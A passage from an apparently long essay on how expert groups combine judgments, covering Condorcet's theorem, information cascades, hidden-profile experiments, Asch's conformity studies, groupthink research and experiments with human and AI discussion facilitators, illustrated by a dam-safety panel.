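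The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of estimates, whether or not people made them independently. But more disagreement doesn't always make the average more accurate. If the true chance had been 3 percent, the geologist's estimate would still have added a lot of diversity, but even more individual error. The average would have been about 5 points off with her estimate and 1.5 points off without it. In an example from *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), everyone in France estimates the gross domestic product of India. The guesses would surely vary enormously, but their average would probably still be far off.

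### Majority votes and the evidence behind them

For yes-or-no questions, the classic argument for separate judgments is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group decides by majority vote on a question with one right answer, each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, larger groups (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

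Adding voters reduces error quickly. If each engineer is independently right 70 percent of the time, one engineer is wrong in 30 percent of cases, a majority vote among three is wrong in about 22 percent, and a majority vote among 15 is wrong in 5 percent. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct ones settles near 70 percent, well above the half that a majority needs.

A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in Condorcet's sense, and neither do sealed envelopes when experts rely on the same file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. We can treat voters as independent once we take as given everything that influences them all, including what the shared evidence happens to show. But sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

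A revised theorem allows for this. Suppose the design files are sound for nine dams in ten and misleading for the tenth. Engineers judge correctly 75 percent of the time with a sound file and 25 percent of the time with a misleading one, so each engineer is still right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority of 15 secret votes is now wrong in about 11 percent of cases instead of 5. Adding engineers still reduces errors, but even a vote of a million would be wrong in 10 percent of cases, because the majority would be wrong whenever the file was misleading.

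Voters may also have reasons to hide their own judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a voter who wants only the correct result and realizes that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. An even split would suggest that half of them had noticed something she missed, so she might vote against her own opinion. If many people reasoned this way, the ballots would lose private information even without discussion. Dietrich and Spiekermann think voters often have good reason to vote sincerely anyway, for instance because they care about expressing their own view.

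### How a cascade starts

When perfectly rational people answer in turn and hear the earlier answers, the group can fail to use most of what its members know. This is called an information cascade, and Sunstein counts it among the failures of discussion. Economists published the first models in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed.

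Suppose a dam is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each engineer in a long line has run a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the tests err independently. The engineers announce "safe" or "unsafe" one at a time, and everyone hears the announcements but sees only their own test result. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an engineer follows his or her own test.

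Ruth speaks first and announces what her test showed. Sam can infer her result and add it to his own. If the two agree, he repeats her answer, and if they conflict, they cancel out and he announces his own result. Either way, the people after him can tell what both tests showed. Suppose Ruth and Sam have both said "safe" and Tara's test says "unsafe". Two results outweigh one, so she says "safe", as she would have done if her own test had agreed. The next engineer therefore learns nothing from Tara's answer and has to reason as she did. From then on, everyone says "safe", whatever their own tests show. If Ruth and Sam had disagreed, their results would have cancelled out, and Tara would have announced her own result, as Ruth did.

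The group follows the first pair to agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5 percent. That is about three times the 5 percent error rate of 15 secret votes, and adding people to the line doesn't reduce the error rate.

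The result depends on the rule for ties. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) uses the same rule as above, but Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people toss a coin. Sam might then say "safe" only because of the coin, so Tara would be following two announcements that contain less evidence. With the coin toss, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25 percent of the time.

Letting the best expert speak first can also do harm. If Ruth's test is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, Sam should follow her even when his own test disagrees, and so should everyone after him. Everyone's answer then depends on Ruth's test alone and is wrong 29 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that some modern courts, such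 as those of the US Navy, use similar orders.

These results count against announcing conclusions in turn, but not against sharing evidence. If each engineer had described the test as well as giving a verdict, later speakers could have added up all the results, and the group would eventually have been almost certain to get the right answer. Precise numbers can also convey evidence. If Tara could say "70 percent safe" instead of "safe", a rational listener could work out her test result. The dam panel's members could name any figure they liked, so deference to the chair or reluctance to make a fuss explains why they settled on 4 percent better than a cascade among rational people does.

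A coarse scale can be worse than a yes or no. In a variant that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, people can choose only 0, 50 or 100 percent, and the penalty is the square of the error. Someone whose test points to 70 percent should choose 50, the nearest option, and so should someone whose test points to 30. The second speaker therefore learns nothing from the first speaker's answer and is in the same position, as is everyone who follows, so every speaker chooses 50 percent.

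Cascades are also fragile. However many people have joined one, it rests on only a little more evidence than a single person has, so one new public fact can end it. *How fragile are information cascades?* also finds that if people sometimes ignore the crowd and follow their private information, wrong cascades break and the group learns the truth, even if people do this less and less often as the line grows. Experts who report their independent impressions instead of their all-things-considered beliefs help the group in the same way. Each may look slightly less accurate, but they give later speakers more information.

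### Evidence that an average leaves out

Sealed estimates prevent cascades, but averaging them can waste evidence. Suppose two experts start from a probability of 50 percent that a dam is unsafe. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence and moves to 70 percent, so the average of their estimates is 70 percent. If they had shared their evidence, both would have moved above 70 percent.

The calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. Two independent pieces multiply them by 49/9, which gives a probability of 49/58, or about 84.5 percent. The same calculation applies to the cascade, where everyone relies on two tests that agree and is therefore wrong about 15.5 percent of the time.

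Averaging probabilities can also conflict with Bayes's theorem when new evidence arrives. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10 and 50 percent, for an average of 30. Both then learn a fact that multiplies the odds by nine, so they move to 50 and 90 percent, for an average of 70. But someone who started from the group's 30 percent and learned the same fact should move to 79 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a geometric average removes this inconsistency. The geometric average of the two experts' odds gives 25 percent before the news and 75 percent after it, as Bayes's theorem requires. However, geometric averaging doesn't recover the missing evidence in the earlier example, since the geometric average of 70 and 70 is 70.

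Forecasters sometimes try to recover it by extremizing, or pushing the average further from the starting probability. A common method is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. For the two experts at 70 percent, squaring the odds of 7/3 gives the correct 84 percent.

The right power depends on how much evidence the experts share. If they reached 70 percent by reading the same inspection report, there is only one piece of evidence, the right answer is 70 percent, and extremizing to 84 makes the group overconfident. If half the strength of each expert's evidence came from a shared report and half from private observations, the right power is 1.5 and the answer is about 78 percent. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the difficulty this overlap creates for a decision maker who believes that experts' opinions depend on shared information. Both experts report 70 percent whether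 their evidence is fully shared, partly shared or independent, so the decision maker can't tell from the reports alone which power is right.

The starting probability matters too. If dams of this kind fail 5 percent of the time, and independent evidence has moved each of two experts from 5 to 10 percent, pooling all the evidence gives about 19 percent. But if a clerk squares the odds without adjusting for the starting point, as if the experts had begun at 50 percent, the result is about 1 percent. That is lower than the starting 5 percent, even though both experts raised their estimates.

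The dam panel has another form of this problem. Six of its members have only the design file, which the geologist has also read. Their estimates may correct mistakes in how she reads the file, but they contain no other evidence against her 30 percent. Averaging the seven figures gives hers one-seventh of the weight, although only hers draws on the photographs. A rule that uses only the figures provides no basis for giving hers more.

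Discussion can correct this by passing evidence from one person to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the effect as a trade-off between two kinds of diversity. Members come to resemble one another because they rely on the same sources, but each relies on more sources than before. After such a discussion, the members' errors are more correlated, so by the formula above, adding members improves the panel's average less. The panel can still be more accurate than before, because each member's error is smaller.

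### Who speaks up in a discussion

That defense of discussion assumes that people share what they know. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) model a group whose members share evidence only when they are losing the argument.

The group must choose between two options, A and B. There is a fixed stock of facts, some favoring A and some favoring B, and the option with more facts on its side is the better one. Here that is A. The discussion then runs as follows:

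1. Each member draws the same number of facts at random and supports the option that most of those facts favor.
2. The group takes a majority vote.
3. Everyone who disagrees with the result discloses all the facts they hold for their own side, apart from any that are already public.
4. All members add these facts to their own, reconsider, and vote again.
5. The group repeats the last two steps until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

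Nobody lies or bows to pressure, and everyone believes every fact. The group can still talk itself into a mistake. In Bauer and Haret's example there are five facts for A and four for B, and three people draw three facts each. Call them Leo, Mia and Nora:

| | Facts before discussion | First vote | Facts after Nora speaks | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
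| Mia | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
| Nora | 1 for A, 2 for B | B | 1 for A, 2 for B | B |

A, the correct option, wins the first vote two to one. Because Nora disagrees, she discloses her two facts for B, both of which are new to Leo and Mia. Leo and Mia now each have three facts for B and two for A, so they switch to B. The group is now unanimous but wrong, and because nobody disagrees, nobody has a reason to mention the facts for A.

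Bauer and Haret then ask how often this happens in very large groups. The answer depends on how many facts each member has seen before the discussion. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 for A and 40 for B, and each member has seen an odd number of them, which prevents ties at the start. Their theorem then gives these results, with a probability that approaches certainty as the group grows:

| Facts each member has seen | First vote | After one round | Final decision |
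|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | A | B | B |
| 41 to 63 | A | B | A |
| 69 to 79 | A | A | A |
| 81 or more | A | No discussion needed | A |

The first vote is always right, as we would expect from Condorcet's theorem. In a large group, B's supporters hold all 40 facts for B between them and disclose them all after the vote. If members have seen 39 facts or fewer, none can have more than 39 for A, so everyone switches to B and the discussion ends. If members have seen between 41 and 63 facts, a few happen to hold more than 40 for A. These members stay with A and, as the new minority, disclose all 60 facts for A, so everyone can see that A is better. If members have seen 69 facts or more, most have enough evidence for A to keep supporting it after B's supporters disclose theirs. The theorem doesn't settle the outcome at 65 or 67 facts.

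The middle range favors letting a discussion run, because if the chair stops it after one round, the group reports the wrong answer just before it would have corrected itself. Bauer and Haret compare reviews on Google Maps, where a business can reply to a customer but the customer can't respond, with computer science conferences, where reviewers can usually keep replying to one another. But they acknowledge that real groups may more often be in the lowest range, where people have seen too little for the discussion to recover.

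In that range, ballots without discussion completely outperform discussion. But the result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that only the losing side discloses evidence. If both sides had to disclose everything, a large group would see 60 facts against 40 and choose A after one round. The second is that members learn nothing from the votes. In a very large group, a majority for A is strong evidence for A, and a rational member would hesitate to abandon A after hearing only from B's supporters. This is Bradley's point that people should learn from one another's opinions as well as their evidence. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their members can't reject evidence or disclose it strategically, which real people often do.

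The rule that losers speak also meant that, in their simulations, groups whose members had seen few facts did better when the facts for A were somewhat harder to find than the facts for B. A's supporters then tended to lose the first vote, which gave them a reason to disclose what they knew.

### How much scientists should tell one another

Bauer and Haret's groups work with a fixed stock of facts. Scientists also produce new facts, and what they believe affects which ones they look for. If they all give up on a theory, they stop collecting the data that might have vindicated it.

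The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with computer simulations in a 2007 article, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with the example of doctors choosing between an established drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one. The new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors think its success rate could be either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then use Bayes's theorem to revise their beliefs, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

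Doctors learn nothing new from prescribing the established drug, because they already know its success rate. So if they all come to prefer it, they stop gathering evidence about the new drug and can never discover that it is better. Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors that were either fully connected, so that everyone saw everyone's results, or arranged in a ring, so that each doctor saw only two neighbors' results. The fully connected groups reached agreement faster but were more likely to agree on the worse drug. When everyone sees an unlucky run of results at once, they can all give up on the new drug together. In a ring, only a few doctors see the bad run, and the others keep testing the new drug long enough to correct it.

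Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions and found that the advantage of sparse communication usually disappears. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, it shrinks to less than 2 percentage points if the new drug works 51 percent of the time, and to nothing if the drug works at least 52.5 percent of the time. The advantage also shrinks in large groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, rings found the better drug in 100 percent of runs and fully connected groups in 99.12 percent, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

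Sparse communication helps in these simulations only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, or the theories make nearly the same predictions. Some important questions are hard in these ways. The benefit also depends on how researchers behave. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, and when they do this often enough, full communication works better.

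The history of stomach ulcers is often used to illustrate premature agreement. On the usual account, researchers in the mid-twentieth century dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, mainly because of one large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist. Researchers later returned to the idea, which led to the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, have reopened the question of whether Palmer's study had that effect, so the case is weak support for the model.

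Zollman's result is more relevant to Solomon's wider search than to her accurate estimate. An expert panel that meets once to assess a dam collects no new data, so it would gain nothing by hiding results from its members. Even for a research field, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than less communication. Scientists can keep sharing results while some of them work on a theory that looks unpromising, or while the field waits for more data before accepting or rejecting one.

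## Experiments on how discussion loses dissent and information

In Bauer and Haret's model, group members always vote for the option they think is better, but real people sometimes give answers they don't believe, even to easy questions. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s arranged for students to hear a whole group misjudge the length of a line.

### Asch's line judgments

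*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one showing a single line and the other showing three. Each student said aloud, in seating order, which of the three lines matched the single one. Only one student was a real subject. The rest were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

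The task was easy. The majority's choice was wrong by at least three-quarters of an inch, and 37 other students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's erred less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a wrong majority erred in 36.8 percent of their answers. Twenty-nine of them never went along with the group, and six did so every time.

Most answers were therefore still correct, which textbooks often leave out. Richard Griggs reviewed 20 recent textbooks and found, according to The Psychologist, that 16 mentioned that about three-quarters of Asch's subjects followed the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent defied it at least once.

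The result has held up. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33 percent. In a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in FORRT's replication database under *Studies of independence and conformity*, people followed the majority 35.4 percent of the time.

In a popular article about the same research, Asch reports that one person who disagreed with the subject had little effect. Two people raised the error rate to 13.6 percent and three raised it to 31.8 percent, but larger majorities, of up to 15, added little more. A dissenter on the dam panel would already have faced three people, the chair and the two members who nodded.

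When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Subjects also made fewer errors when the dissenter was wrong. Their error rate fell to 9 percent when the dissenter always chose a line further from the truth than the majority's, but a dissenter whose answers lay between the majority's and the truth reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

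The support had to last, however. In another version, an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The subjects' errors quickly rose to about the same level as those of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

### Changed minds and changed answers

A wrong answer in this experiment doesn't show what the subject believed. Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards and identified several reasons for going along with the group.

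A very few of those who gave in seemed unaware that they had. Asch doubted that even they had seen the lines differently, and thought they had more likely let themselves become confused. Others saw the lines correctly but decided that so many people couldn't be wrong. One student who made ten errors said that his own choice often still looked best, but he figured the others were right. Another group thought the majority was wrong but agreed with it anyway because they were afraid of looking peculiar.

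The students who trusted the majority came to believe that its answer was probably correct, while those who feared looking peculiar gave that answer without changing their minds. The first group was doing roughly what Sam and Tara do in an information cascade. Some subjects followed the majority even though they suspected that everyone was copying the first speaker.

Some of the independent subjects also thought the majority was probably right, but they reported what they saw because they understood that to be their job. They gave their independent impressions instead of their all-things-considered beliefs.

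Asch also let 14 subjects write their answers after hearing the majority speak. Their error rate was 12.5 percent, about a third of the rate for people who answered aloud. This suggests that much of the conformity was insincere, although the group was small and nearly all of these subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Students who wrote their answers without hearing a majority made almost no errors. A secret ballot at the end of a meeting is therefore likely to protect an expert panel less than sealed estimates at the beginning, because by the end some members may sincerely have adopted the group's mistake.

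Paying people for correct answers had a smaller effect. In Franzen and Mader's experiment, it lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 percent. Payment should matter mainly to people who already suspect that the majority is wrong, so without it at least some subjects probably gave answers they didn't believe. The payments were small, and larger ones might have changed more answers.

Experts rarely face questions as easy as Asch's. In another of Asch's experiments, 18 students judged whether one line was longer or shorter than another while the majority sometimes gave the wrong answer. The students erred about 26 percent of the time when the lines differed by three-quarters of an inch and 57 percent of the time when they differed by a quarter of an inch. Some of the extra errors may have been ordinary mistakes, but people also have better reason to defer when their own evidence is weak. Franzen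 and Mader found 38 percent conformity on political opinions, which nobody can check by measuring.

### Hidden profiles

Asch's subjects had the same evidence as everyone else, so a subject who stayed silent withheld a correct answer but no facts. In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members different facts. Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile because members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

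*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. The numbers below show how many facts of each kind the judges have:

| | Strengths of A | Weaknesses of A | Strengths of B | Weaknesses of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to all three judges | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Known only to the first judge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the second judge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
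| Known only to the third judge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total each judge knows | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total the group knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Candidate A is clearly better, with six strengths and three weaknesses. But each of the three judges knows of only two of A's strengths and all three weaknesses, and of three strengths and two weaknesses for B. All three judges therefore start out preferring B.

A secret vote would also choose B unanimously. Giving confident people more votes wouldn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* points out with a similar example about a criminal suspect. Hidden profiles are therefore awkward evidence for Solomon's view. They show that discussion often fails to bring out private information, but in tasks where separate judgments would almost always fail too.

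In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups mentioned far more shared than private information, by about two standard deviations. Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* that the meta-analysis also found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

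Because researchers design hidden profiles so that everyone's initial evidence favors the wrong option, that figure doesn't measure how often ordinary committees choose wrongly. If private facts mostly supported the option members already preferred, the group could leave them out of the discussion and still choose correctly.

Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two more results from the meta-analysis. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of private information that the group brought out, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion that it spent on private information. Bringing up the geologist's photographs at all seems to matter more than spending most of the panel's meeting on them.

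### Why private facts get lost

Private information can go unmentioned even if nobody is afraid to speak. Suppose each of the seven dam experts has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The photographs, which only the geologist knows about, then have a 30 percent chance of coming up. A fact in the design file, which all seven know, has a 92 percent chance, because it goes unmentioned only if all seven leave it out (0.7⁷, or about 8 percent). With three members, the chance would be 66 percent.

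Larger groups should therefore hear more shared facts without hearing any given private fact more often. Sharika and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the research: larger groups typically talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information, but don't necessarily discuss more of what only one member knows.

Members also make mistakes about what they have read. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option even though the researchers paid them for good decisions. When someone misremembered a shared fact, another member typically corrected it, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact because nobody else had seen it.

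Even facts that come up in discussion may have little effect. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of five American adults to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city's score was its number of favorable facts minus its number of unfavorable ones. Across all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but each member's own information gave the runner-up 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

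Without help, 31 percent of groups chose the best city. If they had added up the favorable and unfavorable facts that members mentioned, 60 percent would have chosen it. So many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but chose another. Facts about the runner-up, which everyone's information initially favored, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the best city. The groups still tended to think they had done well.

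People interpret new facts in light of their existing preferences. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason alone, even if members exchanged all their information and coordinated perfectly. Nicholson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference. Positive feedback then led people to mention more such facts. Members who want their colleagues' respect may therefore learn to say things that support what those colleagues already think.

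### Which parts of groupthink survived testing

All of these failures can occur in groups that are not close-knit. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink, so supporting his theory requires evidence that cohesion makes decisions worse, at least when combined with other conditions such as a directive leader.

Janis's own case studies provide only weak evidence. He compared fiascoes such as the Bay of Pigs with successes such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many of the same people advised Kennedy both times, so a difference in cohesion does not obviously explain the different results. Kennedy had also changed the procedure, for example by staying away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely.

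In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people rate historical accounts of Janis's cases on a standard set of statements about group behavior. The ratings broadly matched Janis's judgments about which groups had shown groupthink. But faults in organization and procedure predicted the symptoms, while cohesion and stress from outside the group didn't.

In a 1977 laboratory study, Matie Flowers compared groups whose leaders pushed their own solution with groups whose leaders encouraged other views. The groups with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, while cohesion made no significant difference. Carrie Leana also found, in a 1985 experiment, that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives. The less cohesive groups in her experiment withheld more information, the opposite of what Janis's theory predicts. These results fit Aldag and Fuller's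 review, which found no consistent support for the full model.

Familiarity, which is distinct from cohesion, may sometimes help groups share information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues and asked them to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when members held different clues, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to add up their opinions. People may find it easier to tell a friend that they know something the friend doesn't.

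Asch noticed something similar at one of the three colleges where he ran his experiment. Subjects there often faced a majority of acquaintances and even friends, and they made errors 33 percent of the time, compared with 43 and 39 percent at the other two colleges. The differences weren't statistically significant, and that college also put special emphasis on independent thinking, so this is at most a hint that friendship doesn't increase conformity.

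The best-supported part of Janis's theory is the claim that a drive for agreement damages judgment. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical thinking solved hidden profiles more often than groups with a norm of consensus. Asch's experiments confirm that people hide doubts from a unanimous group, and Flowers's and Leana's experiments confirm that directive leaders narrow a discussion. Researchers haven't confirmed that cohesion is the cause, or that Janis's eight symptoms form a single syndrome.

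Most of these experiments used students who had never worked together and would soon part, so the experiments are a poor test of a theory about close-knit groups. In PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), Franzen and Mader acknowledge that they too used students. Alsobay and colleagues recruited adults with an average age of 39, but these participants were not experts on the topics they discussed and had ten minutes to reach a decision.

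Those differences could make real panels better or worse. A geologist who expects to work with the same colleagues for ten years has more to lose by annoying them than a student who will never see the group again. But her colleagues also know that she is a geologist and can ask her what she has noticed about the ground.

### What reduces the loss

Discussing facts before conclusions brings the clearest improvement. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt. In the first, researchers gave some people invented reports of what other group members preferred. Of those people, 28 percent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 percent of people who saw no reports. In the second, which used face-to-face groups, 40 percent of the groups that exchanged information before stating preferences found the best option, compared with 7 percent of those that stated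 preferences first.

This is a good reason for a leader to speak last, although the experiments did not test that directly, since they had everyone delay stating a preference, not only the leader. It also suggests that the chair of the dam panel was wrong to open with 3 percent, both because it put pressure on the others and because it turned the discussion toward a figure before anyone had described the evidence. But 60 percent of the groups that began with the facts still failed.

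Private notes made before a discussion could prevent some memory errors, but they can't solve the whole problem. Alsobay and colleagues let participants look at their information throughout the discussion, and most groups still chose badly. The content of the notes probably matters too. A list of facts gives the group something to pool, whereas a written verdict may make its author more attached to a first impression. A panel that also wants estimates could collect them before the meeting and keep them sealed until members have discussed the evidence.

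It also helps if members know who has which information. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which knowing this improved the exchange of information and the decisions. The water authority could begin by announcing that the geologist is there to report on the ground beneath the dam. If she then mentioned the photographs, she would be doing her job rather than contradicting the chair.

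Dissent is more useful when it is genuine. According to Nicholson and colleagues, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups with a dissenting minority shared more information and made better decisions. When Greitemeyer and colleagues told each of three members to argue for a different candidate, the groups discussed more private information but their decisions didn't improve. In a direct comparison in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more and better solutions after hearing someone who sincerely disagreed than after hearing a devil's advocate.

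Assigned dissent can still be better than none. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Asch's dissenters were playing a part too, but his subjects thought they were sincere. A devil's advocate on the dam panel could ask why everyone was so confident in 3 percent, but couldn't produce photographs that only the geologist had.

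Asking people to share what they know doesn't seem to be enough to improve a group's decision. Alsobay and colleagues showed some groups a message that encouraged everyone to share what they knew, and gave others a human or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator prompted quiet members by name and kept track of the arguments. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39 percent of groups with no help. But only 23 percent of groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 30 percent with a human facilitator, 21 percent with the message and 31 percent with no help. These differences in choosing the best city were not statistically significant.

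In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three an AI facilitator while they chose among three job candidates. The facilitator didn't know which candidate was best. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent.

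The task was easier in one respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and the groups therefore started out disagreeing. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, all members had reason to favor the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. When the AI messaged each member privately, groups did not disclose significantly more private information about the best candidate than groups without help, yet they did just as well as groups whose facilitator addressed everyone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout to accept the right answer.

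## Experiments that compare discussion with averaging

Hidden-profile experiments usually compare a group's answer with the best answer its members could have reached by pooling all their information. The water authority instead needs to compare the answer a group gives after its members have influenced one another with the average of what those members believed beforehand.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, made this comparison with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, 12 to a session, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. For two questions they saw no one else's answers, for two they saw the average of the group's previous answers, and for two they saw all 12 previous answers.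 The students could not talk to each other, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy but not for agreement.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true value lay closer to the edge of the group's range. To enclose it, a set of middle estimates had to include about one more student at each end than in groups that did not see others' answers. The students also grew more confident. Sunstein had warned that discussion can have this effect, but these students only saw one another's answers.

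Individual students did improve, however. By the diversity identity, if a group's diversity falls and the error of its average stays the same, its members' own errors must have fallen on average. Simon Farrell confirmed this in a reanalysis of the Zurich data. Seeing the others' answers therefore made a single student's answer more accurate on average, but it did little to improve the average of all 12 and removed information about how uncertain the students had been.

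Lorenz and colleagues showed the students the ordinary average of the guesses but judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses. They used the geometric mean because many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. For Switzerland's population density, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometer, while the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, so seeing an inflated figure nudged the groups toward the truth. This accidental effect probably explains why the groups that saw the average had slightly smaller errors by the end.

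### Whose numbers carry weight

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017 and reached a more favorable conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to make estimates from pictures, such as the number of calories in a plate of food. Each person answered three times, either alone or in a network of 40 where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone in a decentralized network had the same number of connections, while one member of a centralized network had far more than anyone else. As in Zurich, people exchanged only numbers.

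In the decentralized networks, social influence made both the individuals and the group average significantly more accurate, according to the summary in *On the graph theory of majority illusions*. In the centralized networks, the average followed the central member, so it was as likely to get worse as to get better.

Exchanging estimates can improve a group's average when the more accurate members revise less. Suppose a meal contains 600 calories and three people guess 550, 800 and 900, for an average of 750. If each moves halfway toward the average of the other two, the new guesses are 700, 762.5 and 787.5, and their average is still 750. But if the first person is surer of her answer and moves only a tenth of the way, she ends at 580 and the average falls to 710. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less.

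Now suppose the first two people can see only the third person's guess of 900, while the third sees both of theirs. If everyone moves halfway, the average rises to 787.5, further from the truth. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves the general principle that influence improves a group's estimate when the more accurate members have relatively more of it, and harms the estimate when they have less.

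The Zurich groups were also decentralized, since everyone in them received the same information, so the shape of the network can't explain why they failed to improve. Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the gain, with only 24 group answers in each condition. But the gain isn't guaranteed even in decentralized networks. In a later experiment by Becker on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate while the group average stayed about the same.

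The effect of social influence also depends on the spread of first answers. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the network alone is not enough to predict that effect. The Zurich answers suggest one reason, because the ordinary average there was closer to the truth than individual first answers in only 21 percent of cases. A group that copied one typical member would usually have done better than a group that moved toward its own average, so a central member would not always have been a disadvantage.

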